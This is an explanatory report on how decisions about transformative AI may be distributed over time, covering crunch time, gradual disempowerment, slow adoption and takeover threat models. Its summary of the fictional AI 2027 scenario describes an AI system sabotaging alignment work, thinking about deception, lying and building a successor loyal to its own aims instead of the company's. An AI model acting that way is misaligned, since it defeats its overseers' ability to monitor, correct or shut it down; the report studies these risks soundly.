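# When the Most Important Decisions About Transformative AI Are Made: in One Short Period, Over Decades, or Already in the Past

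## What it means for decisions to be distributed over time

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. How that change turns out depends partly on people's decisions, such as whether a company releases a model, whether a government bans a use of it, or what a research team works on. These decisions vary greatly in importance, and they are made at different times. Some writers on AI expect nearly everything that matters to be decided in a single future period of about a year. Others expect the choices to be spread over decades, with no single decisive period. Still others think the big choices have already been made, or will be made by people not yet born. This disagreement affects ordinary plans. For example, a student considering a two-year degree before starting work on AI policy needs some idea of which decisions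 will still be open in two years.

The term "transformative AI" comes from the world of grantmaking. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set it out for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. His short definition is the comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a longer one, under which any of three things would do:

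- AI systems that could, without human help, do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- AI systems that could do, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

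None of these requires a machine that thinks like a person or can do everything a person can. A system that only sped up science could qualify. That makes "transformative AI" a broader term than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can) or "superintelligence" (an intellect far beyond humans in nearly every domain).

Luke Muehlhauser (2019) complained in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that readers tend to underrate how large a change the definition requires. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the looser uses of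 "transformative" into three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Plain "transformative" AI changes most of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is the level Karnofsky and Muehlhauser mean.

All three levels in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's account require what they call practically irreversible change. A change is practically irreversible if, once it has happened, no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Their example is electricity, because trying to get rid of it now would probably kill a great many people. This condition matters for timing because no moment would be much more important than any other if the next generation could always undo the last one's mistakes.

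### Importance, leverage and crunch time

In January 2023, Rose Hadshar's Effective Altruism Forum post *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* proposed a simple way to think about how decisions are distributed over time, which starts with the set of all decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out. A commenter gave examples: OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, an engineer's choice of what a model gets rewarded for in training, a company's choice to publish or hide a capability, and the writing of a law. The commenter also listed the public's tastes, which nobody decides in the usual sense, so it isn't always clear what belongs in the set.

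Decisions in the set differ in importance and leverage. The *importance* of a decision is how much the long-run outcome depends on which way it goes. *Leverage* is how much a given actor's effort can change a decision or an outcome (Hadshar speaks of how easy a decision is to influence). A decision's importance is the same for everyone, but leverage over it varies with the people someone knows and the resources they command. One of Hadshar's examples is how many steps separate someone from the US President. Nobody has leverage over a decision already made, however important, and probably nobody has leverage over some future decisions either, though it may be hard to say which. Hadshar adds in a footnote that predictability matters too, since it is difficult to influence something one cannot foresee.

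The importance of decisions has one distribution over time, and importance weighted by a person's leverage has another. The second will differ between a civil servant and an engineer at an AI company, and it is the one a person needs when planning a career. *Timelines to what?*, a proposal about career planning, applies such leverage weights to forecasts of AI's arrival.

*Crunch time* is a period in which important decisions are unusually concentrated. Hadshar's main point is that there may be no such period, although people in AI safety were already using the phrase as though one were certain to come. She grants that the phrase has uses. People can use it to decide when to stop building up skills and money and start acting directly. It also conveys a lot of information about the world in two words, and it might help many people act at the same time. But a crunch time that lasts a day has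 little in common with one that lasts five years, and one actor making one choice is very different from many thousands of actors making many thousands of choices.

People might also not notice that crunch time has begun. Hadshar contrasts a world in which a well-informed person's probability that it has begun jumps from 5% to 65% with a world in which it hovers at 48% indefinitely. In the second world, people couldn't use the concept to tell when to act, even if the important decisions really were concentrated in a short period. One AI company might know while everyone else does not. Hadshar wrote in a reply to a comment that she saw no consensus on the best warning signs and little careful work on them. Nearly three years later, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in an interview with Rob Wiblin, was still asking AI companies to publish basic indicators, such as the share of changes to their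 code that AI both writes and reviews.

### The shapes a distribution can take

Picture a chart with time along the bottom and, at each date, a bar for the importance of the decisions that fall there. Hadshar sketches several such charts, and the possibilities she raises come to roughly these:

- The bars may stand mostly near the present or mostly far off. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive help with this without settling it, because the decisions that shape a technology can come long before the technology or long after.
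- There may be few bars or many. At one extreme a single team makes a single choice, and everything else is detail.
- The bars may bunch into one peak, which is crunch time in the strict sense.
- They may form several peaks, with quieter stretches between.
- They may shrink slowly, as people lose influence to AI systems bit by bit and their remaining decisions matter less and less. The name for this process is gradual disempowerment.
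- They may stop dead. If an AI system (or a small group that controls one) seizes power, the part of the chart to the right of that date is empty for everybody else.

Several of these can hold at once. For example, a chart can have two peaks and then end abruptly. Charts may also differ between fields, so that "crunch time" comes in a different year for people who work on AI policy in Washington than for people who work on the technical safety of models. Hadshar doubts that individuals' charts diverge wildly, but she thinks those for government and AI companies could differ moderately.

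People can choose, within limits, how decisions about transformative AI are distributed over time. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describe his proposal, Plan A, under which governments and companies would replace a race to superintelligence with about a decade of slower and more transparent development. If anyone carried out this plan, choices that would otherwise be crowded into a short period could be spread over years. The decision to slow down would itself be among the most important.

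### Settled, steerable, and steerable by whom

The question "when will it be too late?" combines three separate questions: when the outcome is settled, when someone could still knowingly change it, and when a particular actor could still do so.

An outcome can be settled long before people feel its effects. Muehlhauser suggests in a footnote that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. He thinks there is a decent chance that AI developments over a few decades will similarly guarantee an enormous change before it shows up in people's lives. Anyone who looked only at the visible change would then date the decisive period much too late.

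People can make an important decision without knowing that it is important. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the QWERTY keyboard as a mild example. Its layout dates from a patent of 1878 and is now very unlikely to change, even though many people think it a poor one. Whoever designed it affected more than a century of typists, and presumably had no idea of this. By the time anyone could see how much depended on the layout, it had become too hard to change. The choice was important, but it's a stretch to say that it gave anyone an opportunity to knowingly influence the long-run outcome. Some decisions about AI may be similar, made by people who are thinking about next month's product.

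Different actors can lose their influence at different times. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people working to reduce AI risk should plan around their own point of no return, the time after which they have lost most of their present ability to change the outcome, and that this may come years before the milestones forecasters usually track. A company's board, for example, may still fully control a system months after outside researchers have lost any say in the matter.

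The three dates have a fixed order. The last moment when a particular actor can knowingly change the outcome cannot come after the last moment when anyone can, and neither can come after the outcome is settled. How far apart the dates are is an open question, and much of the apparent disagreement about when the key decisions fall comes from people talking about different dates.

### A simple measure of importance

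Phrases such as "most of the importance" need a numerical measure of importance to be meaningful. The measure used here is an illustration made for this report, not an established statistic. It represents the long-run value of the future as a number, which is uncertain before any of the decisions are made. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a standard way to express that uncertainty. Each decision removes some of the uncertainty, and its importance is the share of the original variance that it removes.

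Suppose three independent choices could each go either way with equal probability. The first moves the value of the future up or down by 10 points, the second by 20, and the third by 10. A move of 10 either way has a variance of 10², or 100, and a move of 20 has a variance of 400. The variances of independent choices add up, so the total is 600.

| Choice | Moves the value by | Variance | Share of total |
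|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 either way | 100 | 1/6 |
| Second | 20 either way | 400 | 2/3 |
| Third | 10 either way | 100 | 1/6 |

The distribution has a clear peak in the middle, partly because of the squaring. The second choice moves the value only twice as far as either of the others but gets four times the share.

Real decisions are seldom independent, and an early one often determines whether a later one happens at all. Suppose the first choice has a 50% chance of going badly, which makes the future worth 0 whatever anyone does afterwards. If it goes well, a second choice makes the future worth 30 or 70 with equal probability. The average value is 25 and the total variance is 825. The first choice moves the expected value from 25 to either 0 or 50, so it accounts for 25², or 625, of the variance, about 76% of the total. The second choice still moves the value by 20 either way, as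 the second choice in the table does, but it arises only half the time, so it accounts for the remaining 24%.

For someone who lives after the gate has opened, the later choice holds all of the remaining uncertainty. They could fairly say that everything depends on that choice, even though someone living before the gate opened could fairly have said that most of it depended on the gate. A claim about how decisions are distributed over time therefore depends on the date from which it is made, even if that date is left unstated.

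Bob Jacobs (2020), in *A Toy Model of Hingeyness*, begins with the range between the best and worst totals still possible instead of variance. ("Hingeyness" is forum slang for how much the future hinges on a given time.) In a branching tree of choices, that range can never grow, so by this standard a later decision can never be more important than an earlier one. In his first example, one opening move leads to a total of 10 or 11 and the other to a total of 4 or 10. The opening choice has the widest range, from 4 to 11. If every choice is 50:50, though, the opening choice accounts for only about 40% of the variance and the later choices for 60%, because one of them decides between 4 and 10. Jacobs ends by recommending separate names for the breadth of the range, the speed at which it narrows, and how sharply the outcomes divide into very good and very bad.

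A commenter on his post objected that a wide range of possible futures is no evidence of control, and gave a game as an example. Eleven players in turn choose 0 or 1, each seeing the earlier moves, and everyone wins a prize if the number of 1s is odd. When the first player moves, winning and losing are both possible, but that player has no control over the result because the eleventh player can always determine it. Variance is a better measure of control here than range. If everyone plays at random, the chance of winning stays at one half through the first ten moves, so the last move accounts for all the variance in the outcome.

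The measure is limited because it counts luck as well as choice. If the gate in the example were a coin toss, or a technical fact that no one can alter, such as whether AI systems turn out to be easy to control, its share would still be 76%, even though there would be no decision to influence. The measure can also miss control that does exist. If all eleven players know that the last one wants the prize, there is no uncertainty to remove, so the measure gives that player a share of zero despite their complete control. The probabilities for AI are also disputed, so the measure is better for stating a view exactly than for testing it.

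### Four views of the shape

Four views dominate the argument, and each is a claim about where most of the importance lies.

The first possibility is that decisions made in one short period ahead will outweigh nearly all others. That period could be the months after AI has automated AI research. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that society might then have six, twelve or eighteen months before radical superintelligence arrives.

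The second view is that the important decisions are spread over decades, either fairly evenly or in several clusters. Cotra says people who want AI to go faster believe that, by default, its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread through the economy, which fits this view.

The third view is that the most important decisions about transformative AI have already been made. On this view, people can now make only marginal adjustments or, at worst, human influence is already declining.

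According to the fourth view, the largest decisions come later, perhaps much later, so the bars rise toward the right of the chart. The philosopher William MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources does if spent directly at that time. If the largest decisions are far off and influentialness will be higher then, it may be better to save resources than to spend them now.

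## The view that the key decisions fall in one short period ahead

Someone who thinks that one short period will outweigh all the others needs four premises:

1. AI systems will take over AI research, and progress in AI will then speed up greatly.
2. While progress is that fast, the leading developer's small head start will grow into an advantage large enough to dominate everyone else.
3. Whoever has that advantage can settle how the long run goes.
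4. Earlier events will not already have fixed what they choose.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If progress doesn't speed up, decisions about AI will probably come at the usual pace of politics and business. If nobody pulls far ahead, many actors will keep some influence. If a dominant actor can't make its choices last, later generations can revise them. If the outcome is already settled by the time the choice arises, the important decision came earlier. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give all four together only about a 41% chance.

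### How research by AI would compress the decisions

An *intelligence explosion* is very fast AI progress that results from AI systems doing the research that improves AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents a month-by-month scenario in which one happens at a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company trains a model that is good at AI research, runs many copies of it as researchers, uses what they discover to train a better model, and repeats. The scenario tracks the pace with a multiplier, which is the number of weeks of ordinary progress in algorithms that the company makes in one week. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 in September 2027. Overall AI progress speeds up less. A multiplier of 10 makes it only about five times faster, because *AI 2027* attributes only about half of current progress to algorithms and the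 rest to computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that rapid change doesn't require this loop. They estimate that the cognitive work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. Once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if the loop never starts, computing power soon stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now.

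*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several things this progress would bring: new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. Each would force people to make choices that are hard to reverse, and these choices would come in rapid succession. This is good support for the idea that decisions would bunch together, but weaker support for a single decisive moment, because the choices concern different technologies and would fall to different people over several years.

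### From a small lead to a decisive one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument about head starts its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether one project gains such a lead depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence and how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival. If the transition takes days and the rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the transition took months or a few years.

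In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027. OpenBrain's use of AI makes its algorithmic progress 25 times as fast as usual, so two months is worth just over four years of ordinary progress in algorithms, or a little over two years of overall AI progress if algorithms account for half of it. DeepCent's algorithmic progress is only 10 times as fast as usual, so the gap is growing. A lead that would hardly matter in another industry starts to look like a military advantage, and American officials wonder whether a six-month lead would be enough to leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattacks.

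This arithmetic has two problems. First, factories don't speed up as much as software research does. In *AI 2027*, the new robot industry reaches a million robots a month only at the end of 2028, a year after superintelligence, and a rival two months behind has time to catch up while the leader builds. The leader would have to stop it by some faster means, such as hacking or political influence. Second, progress in algorithms can run out. In one example, human researchers in a field would hit diminishing returns after five to ten years. AI systems working 100 times as fast would hit them after 18 to 37 days, and a rival one month behind could then catch up soon after the leader stalls.

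A one-month gap is plausible. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a variant of the scenario, notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, so it gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind. In the original, the nearest rivals start three to nine months behind.

Even in *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal and design a joint successor in both endings, rather than one simply defeating the other. The argument therefore doesn't need a single winner. It only needs very few parties to come out ahead and be able to settle matters between themselves, which is easier to believe than one company gaining control of the world through a lead of a few weeks.

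### What a dominant actor could settle

Bostrom argued that a project with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to form a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making body at the top. One objection is that the United States didn't take over the world when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949. It's debatable whether that advantage was large enough to be decisive. Bostrom replied that a superintelligent AI would be less likely to hold back than a human government, since governments are often averse to big gambles, follow rules that limit what they will do, and have trouble acting as one.

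A ruler today depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, but someone who controls enough obedient AI systems might not need them. A ten-year dictatorship would be terrible, but it wouldn't by itself settle the long run. The premise also requires the result to last, which it might if the same systems went on enforcing a settlement after the people who made it were dead.

### Which decisions would fall in the period

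Developers would have to decide when to hand over research to AI. In *AI 2027* this happens gradually: by June 2027 most of the people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully, though research would still slow by half without them. Handing over research can lead to handing over much more. In *AI #197*, a December 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a debate about whether to give the future over to AI. He and many others opposed it, but he argues that the pressures in favour will be very strong once superintelligence exists, and that those who reject a handover still need a plan.

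Somebody also has to choose which goals to train into the systems. OpenBrain has a document of goals and rules for its models, but most of its training rewards success at difficult tasks and only a small part rewards honesty. Another decision is who commands the systems. In the scenario, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, backs off after employees protest, and sets up a joint committee with the company instead.

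Of these choices, people at real companies have most openly discussed whether to slow down. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) His colleague Leo Gao compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race, in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Finally, people may have to decide how to respond to an inconclusive warning sign, and the outcome of *AI 2027* depends on such a decision.

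### One vote in October 2027

In September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system that is better at AI research than any human. Monitoring by an older model shows that adding random noise to the copies improves their work on some alignment tasks, as if they had been using some of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal states also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover at odd times. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and nobody has proof. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to the weaker Agent-3. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government responds by setting up the joint Oversight Committee.

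The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. They say America could slow down and keep its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with more safety training and better monitoring.

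In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's, and the committee grants Agent-5 more and more autonomy. *AI 2027* calls December 2027 probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

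In the slowdown ending, two people change sides and the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the system down. It then builds a less capable replacement whose reasoning people can read. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so even the better ending is hardly a success.

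The story is better described as half a dozen important decisions within a year than as one, because other choices besides the vote matter in both endings. In the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions in November in return for a pause, and the President turns them down. In the slowdown ending, the committee still has to decide who may change the AI's goals and whether to let both presidential candidates use it, and by April 2028 OpenBrain must decide whether to trust a superintelligent successor.

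The two endings also aren't a forecast of even odds. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This preparation makes the story more careful than most fiction, but it can't show that a real committee would be so evenly split.

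The authors have also moved their dates several times. Lifland said in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year but had somewhat later medians. That July they pushed their model's median back by a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The project's next update shortened the timelines slightly.

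A larger change came in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate. They calculated that, if METR was right, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. They meant a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Only in August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of it arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thought others were overreacting.

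Swings like these are a reason to distrust any particular year. They weaken the four premises less, since none of the premises depends on a date. But an earlier date leaves less time to prepare, which affects whether any decisions are still open when the period begins.

### From a day to five years

People who share the basic view can disagree widely about what the period would be like. In *AI 2027*, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything over the course of 2027. *AI 2027* says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was on course to go through this development in a single year. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within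 six to twelve months.

| Version | Length of the period | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's fastest transition | Minutes to days | One project, or its AI system |
| *AI 2027* as written | About a year | A ten-vote committee, the President and a few executives |
| The same, five times slower | About five years | Probably many more companies, officials and voters |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A few years to a decade | People in many countries and fields |

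The length of the period affects the view's premises in opposite directions. A very short period makes it easy to believe that a small head start is decisive, because rivals have no time to respond. But it also leaves hardly any time to deliberate, so the outcome depends mostly on what is already in place, such as the AI system's goals and who has access to it. Five years allows time for elections, new laws and changes of mind, so much less is fixed in advance, but rivals also have more time to catch up. The view is most convincing for a period in between, perhaps several months to two years, when the leader can pull away and people still have time to choose.

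### The objection from preparation

Even if the committee meets, has ten votes, and the future depends on what it does, its choice may still depend on what other people did years earlier. The best-known proposal that relies on this point comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if built with anything like current methods. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher call for governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development around the world. An internationally coordinated halt would come later.

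Governments need to start early because a halt requires things that no one can produce in a week. They have to know where the advanced chips are, have the legal power to stop companies from using them, and be able to check that other countries have stopped too. Without these, a vote to stop when the alarming evidence arrives may just give a rival the lead. One could then say that the important decision was the earlier one about whether to prepare for a halt, because it determined whether the committee's vote could work.

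Much in *AI 2027* itself supports this. In early 2026 OpenBrain's security is good enough only against low-level attackers. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which helps to explain why DeepCent is so close behind in October. Over the summer American diplomats consider what an arms control treaty would look like, but China's overtures lead nowhere. Officials do agree to have an emergency shutdown system for American data centres. By the time of the vote, the government has prepared to switch off its own computers but has no way to make China do the same, and this is the main argument for continuing.

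Defenders of the short-period view can reply that earlier decisions can influence a later choice without settling it. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 and a bad one 0, and the vote determines which happens. Governments are equally likely to prepare or not. If they prepare, the committee stops with probability *p*, and if they don't, it stops with probability 1 − *p*. Under the variance measure of importance, preparation then accounts for (2*p* − 1)² of the total, and the vote for the rest. If preparation raises the chance of stopping from 25% to 75%, it accounts for only a quarter of the total. To account for half, it would have to raise the chance from about 15% to 85%.

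That example assumes that a vote to stop works even without preparation, which MIRI would dispute. If an unprepared stop always fails, and a prepared committee is equally likely to stop or continue, preparation accounts for a third of the importance. If a prepared committee is 90% likely to stop, preparation's share rises to 82%. So the objection succeeds if the means to halt are both necessary and nearly sufficient for a halt. In the slowdown ending they aren't necessary, since the committee slows down without a treaty and humans still keep control. But OpenBrain loses its lead, and things go well partly because the United States has far more computing power.

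The means also seem unlikely to be sufficient. An off switch lets somebody stop, but the companies and officials who can use it may have a lot to lose by doing so. The evidence about Agent-4 doesn't exist until Agent-4 does, so nobody can judge it years ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can usefully prepare now, because they can't leave every challenge to later, more capable AI systems, but that they will still have to make some choices later.

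The reply is weakest against agreements that take the choice away from the people who would otherwise make it. Plan A, the slowdown that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now propose, includes a verified agreement between the United States and China. If both governments signed and kept such an agreement, the committee might never face its vote. Governments could also specify in a treaty which test results require a halt, so that officials would only have to confirm that a system had produced them. MIRI's off switch does not by itself settle who would use it or on what evidence. Settling those questions beforehand would leave fewer decisions for the short period.

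## The view that decisions are spread over decades or come in clusters

People who expect the important decisions about AI to be spread over decades have different reasons. Some expect people to lose influence gradually, through thousands of sensible-looking decisions to let an AI system do a job. Others expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did, which would leave time to fix mistakes. Still others expect several busy periods, each centred on a different use of AI or a different group of decision-makers, with quieter years between them. All of them doubt that a lead in AI research would quickly turn into control over everything else.

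### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the pessimistic version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, boycott, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because institutions have always needed people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology needs believers. If AI systems can fill those roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

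Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Someone can buy a coffee because other people benefit from growing, shipping and brewing it, and because an employer benefits from paying the coffee drinker to do other work. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, people moved into more complex work, but AI could compete for that work too. A firm that insisted on human approval for each decision would be slower than its rivals, and investors would prefer the rivals. Students and employers would also stop paying for training in skills they expect AI to have soon, which would make AI the better choice even earlier.

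Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, living on investments or state payments, while a growing share of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

The argument about culture borrows from the study of evolution. Communities that adopt ruinous beliefs tend to fail, and the beliefs disappear with them, which has always limited how far such beliefs spread. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most content, an idea can keep spreading even if it harms people. The argument's example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data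 of later models, and other companies' models now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The case did little harm and is thin evidence for a claim about all of culture, but it does show a pattern spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily.

States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and everyday compliance with the law. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, whereas automated forces might not, and a government with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, and politicians would still vote on laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean.

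These systems may not keep each other in check. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but influence works just as well in the other direction. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one system can also move the problem to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still eat, but they lose political bargaining power because they now depend on the state for money and the state no longer depends on them. If they then ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it more control over what they read and believe, which makes it harder to organise against it.

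This scenario doesn't need anyone to make a momentous choice, or any single advance in AI to set it off. But importance isn't necessarily spread evenly over the small choices. Suppose a hundred firms are deciding whether to replace their managers with AI, and any firm that refuses loses its customers to one that doesn't. The market ends up in about the same place whatever one firm does, so that firm's choice has almost no importance. If competition makes the result certain, even the hundred choices together have almost no importance.

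The important decisions are then the ones that change the terms of competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests measures such as taxing revenue from AI, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and limiting what AI systems may own. A country that adopts such measures alone may fall behind countries that don't, so it matters a lot whether governments act together. These decisions are much rarer than decisions to automate a job, and legislatures and treaty conferences tend to make them in bursts. The opportunities to change the process might therefore come in clusters even if the process itself is smooth.

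### Slow adoption and repeated correction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, and they are much more hopeful. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" came out in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. As Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they compared AI with electricity, the car and the internet, and didn't claim it was boring or unimportant.

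The newsletter AI as Normal Technology later restated the thesis as the claim that a long causal chain connects improvements in AI capabilities to changes in society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, rather than when a laboratory develops it. People therefore have many chances to intervene, even if capabilities improve quickly, and neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against the thesis.

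*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the transcript of a keynote that Narayanan gave in Seoul, divides the chain into four stages and illustrates them with software engineering:

- Researchers improve the underlying models.
- Companies turn the models into products, such as coding agents.
- Early users learn what the products are good for.
- Organisations rearrange their work around the technology. This stage takes decades, and Narayanan says it has hardly begun even in software.

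Factories went through something similar with electricity. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric power source and kept the rest of the building as it was, with disappointing results. Over about 40 years they learned that electricity could carry power to wherever a worker needed it, so they could lay out the whole factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired people, and governments had to write new labour laws.

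Slow adoption lets people respond to effects they have seen, which is much easier than predicting them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted mostly did not happen. At each stage, different people can act on what they learn. A company can redesign its product, a hospital can stop using it, and a legislature can change the law.

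If the transition to transformative AI takes decades, governments could have repeated chances to correct bad decisions. Suppose a government adopts a bad rule about AI and reviews it every five years, with a 40% chance of fixing it each time. After six reviews, or 30 years, the chance that the rule is still in force is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, so the original decision would have little long-run effect. If the transition took only two years, it would be over before the first review.

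The 2025 restatement says that the thesis would still hold if AI started to improve itself, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system. A better drug-discovery model, for example, doesn't remove the need for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. By July 2026, Narayanan was describing the framework as correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and he named self-improvement as one possible cause. He still thinks that no milestone in a laboratory would put everyone out of work overnight. But his newer wording is a concession to people who expect an intelligence explosion, because the slow view now holds only as long as the event they predict hasn't happened.

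In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The logic seems right, since twenty years of slow adoption would be good evidence about the twenty-first year only if the technology were still doing the same kind of thing.

A harder problem for the thesis is that some dangerous uses of AI hardly need anyone to adopt it. In *AI 2027*, the system that worries the safety team works inside the company that built it, so no customers or factories have to adopt it first. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment. But they say this case about safety overlaps very little with their case about the economy, so a reader can accept one without the other. Slow adoption gives a legislature time to rewrite employment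 law, but it doesn't by itself give anyone time to respond to a system that escapes during testing.

Slow institutions are also a mixed blessing, because they can delay both a new technology and the correction of a known mistake for decades. Air traffic control, which the newsletter mentions, is an example of both. It still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks are obvious. A bad decision about AI could also go uncorrected for decades.

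The deeper disagreement is between these two slow views. Narayanan and Kapoor think that more time gives people more chances to fix problems, while Kulveit and colleagues think that people have less power to fix them the longer AI goes on replacing people. Who is right depends mainly on what people can still do after AI has spread, and much less on how fast it spreads.

### Several decisive periods

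Political scientists call the eventful periods in an otherwise fairly stable history *critical junctures*. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define one as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect some outcome. The period only has to be short compared with its effects, so five years of negotiation can count if the result lasts for fifty. They consider a juncture more critical the more it raises the likelihood that choices matter above the normal level, and the longer its effects last relative to the juncture itself.

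Anyone who calls a period a "critical juncture" has to say which outcome it was critical for, because the same period can be critical for one institution and routine for another. Capoccia and Kelemen also insist that a critical juncture may pass without any change. If people had real alternatives but ended up restoring the old arrangement, the period was still critical. Someone who looked only for dramatic changes would miss every period in which change nearly happened.

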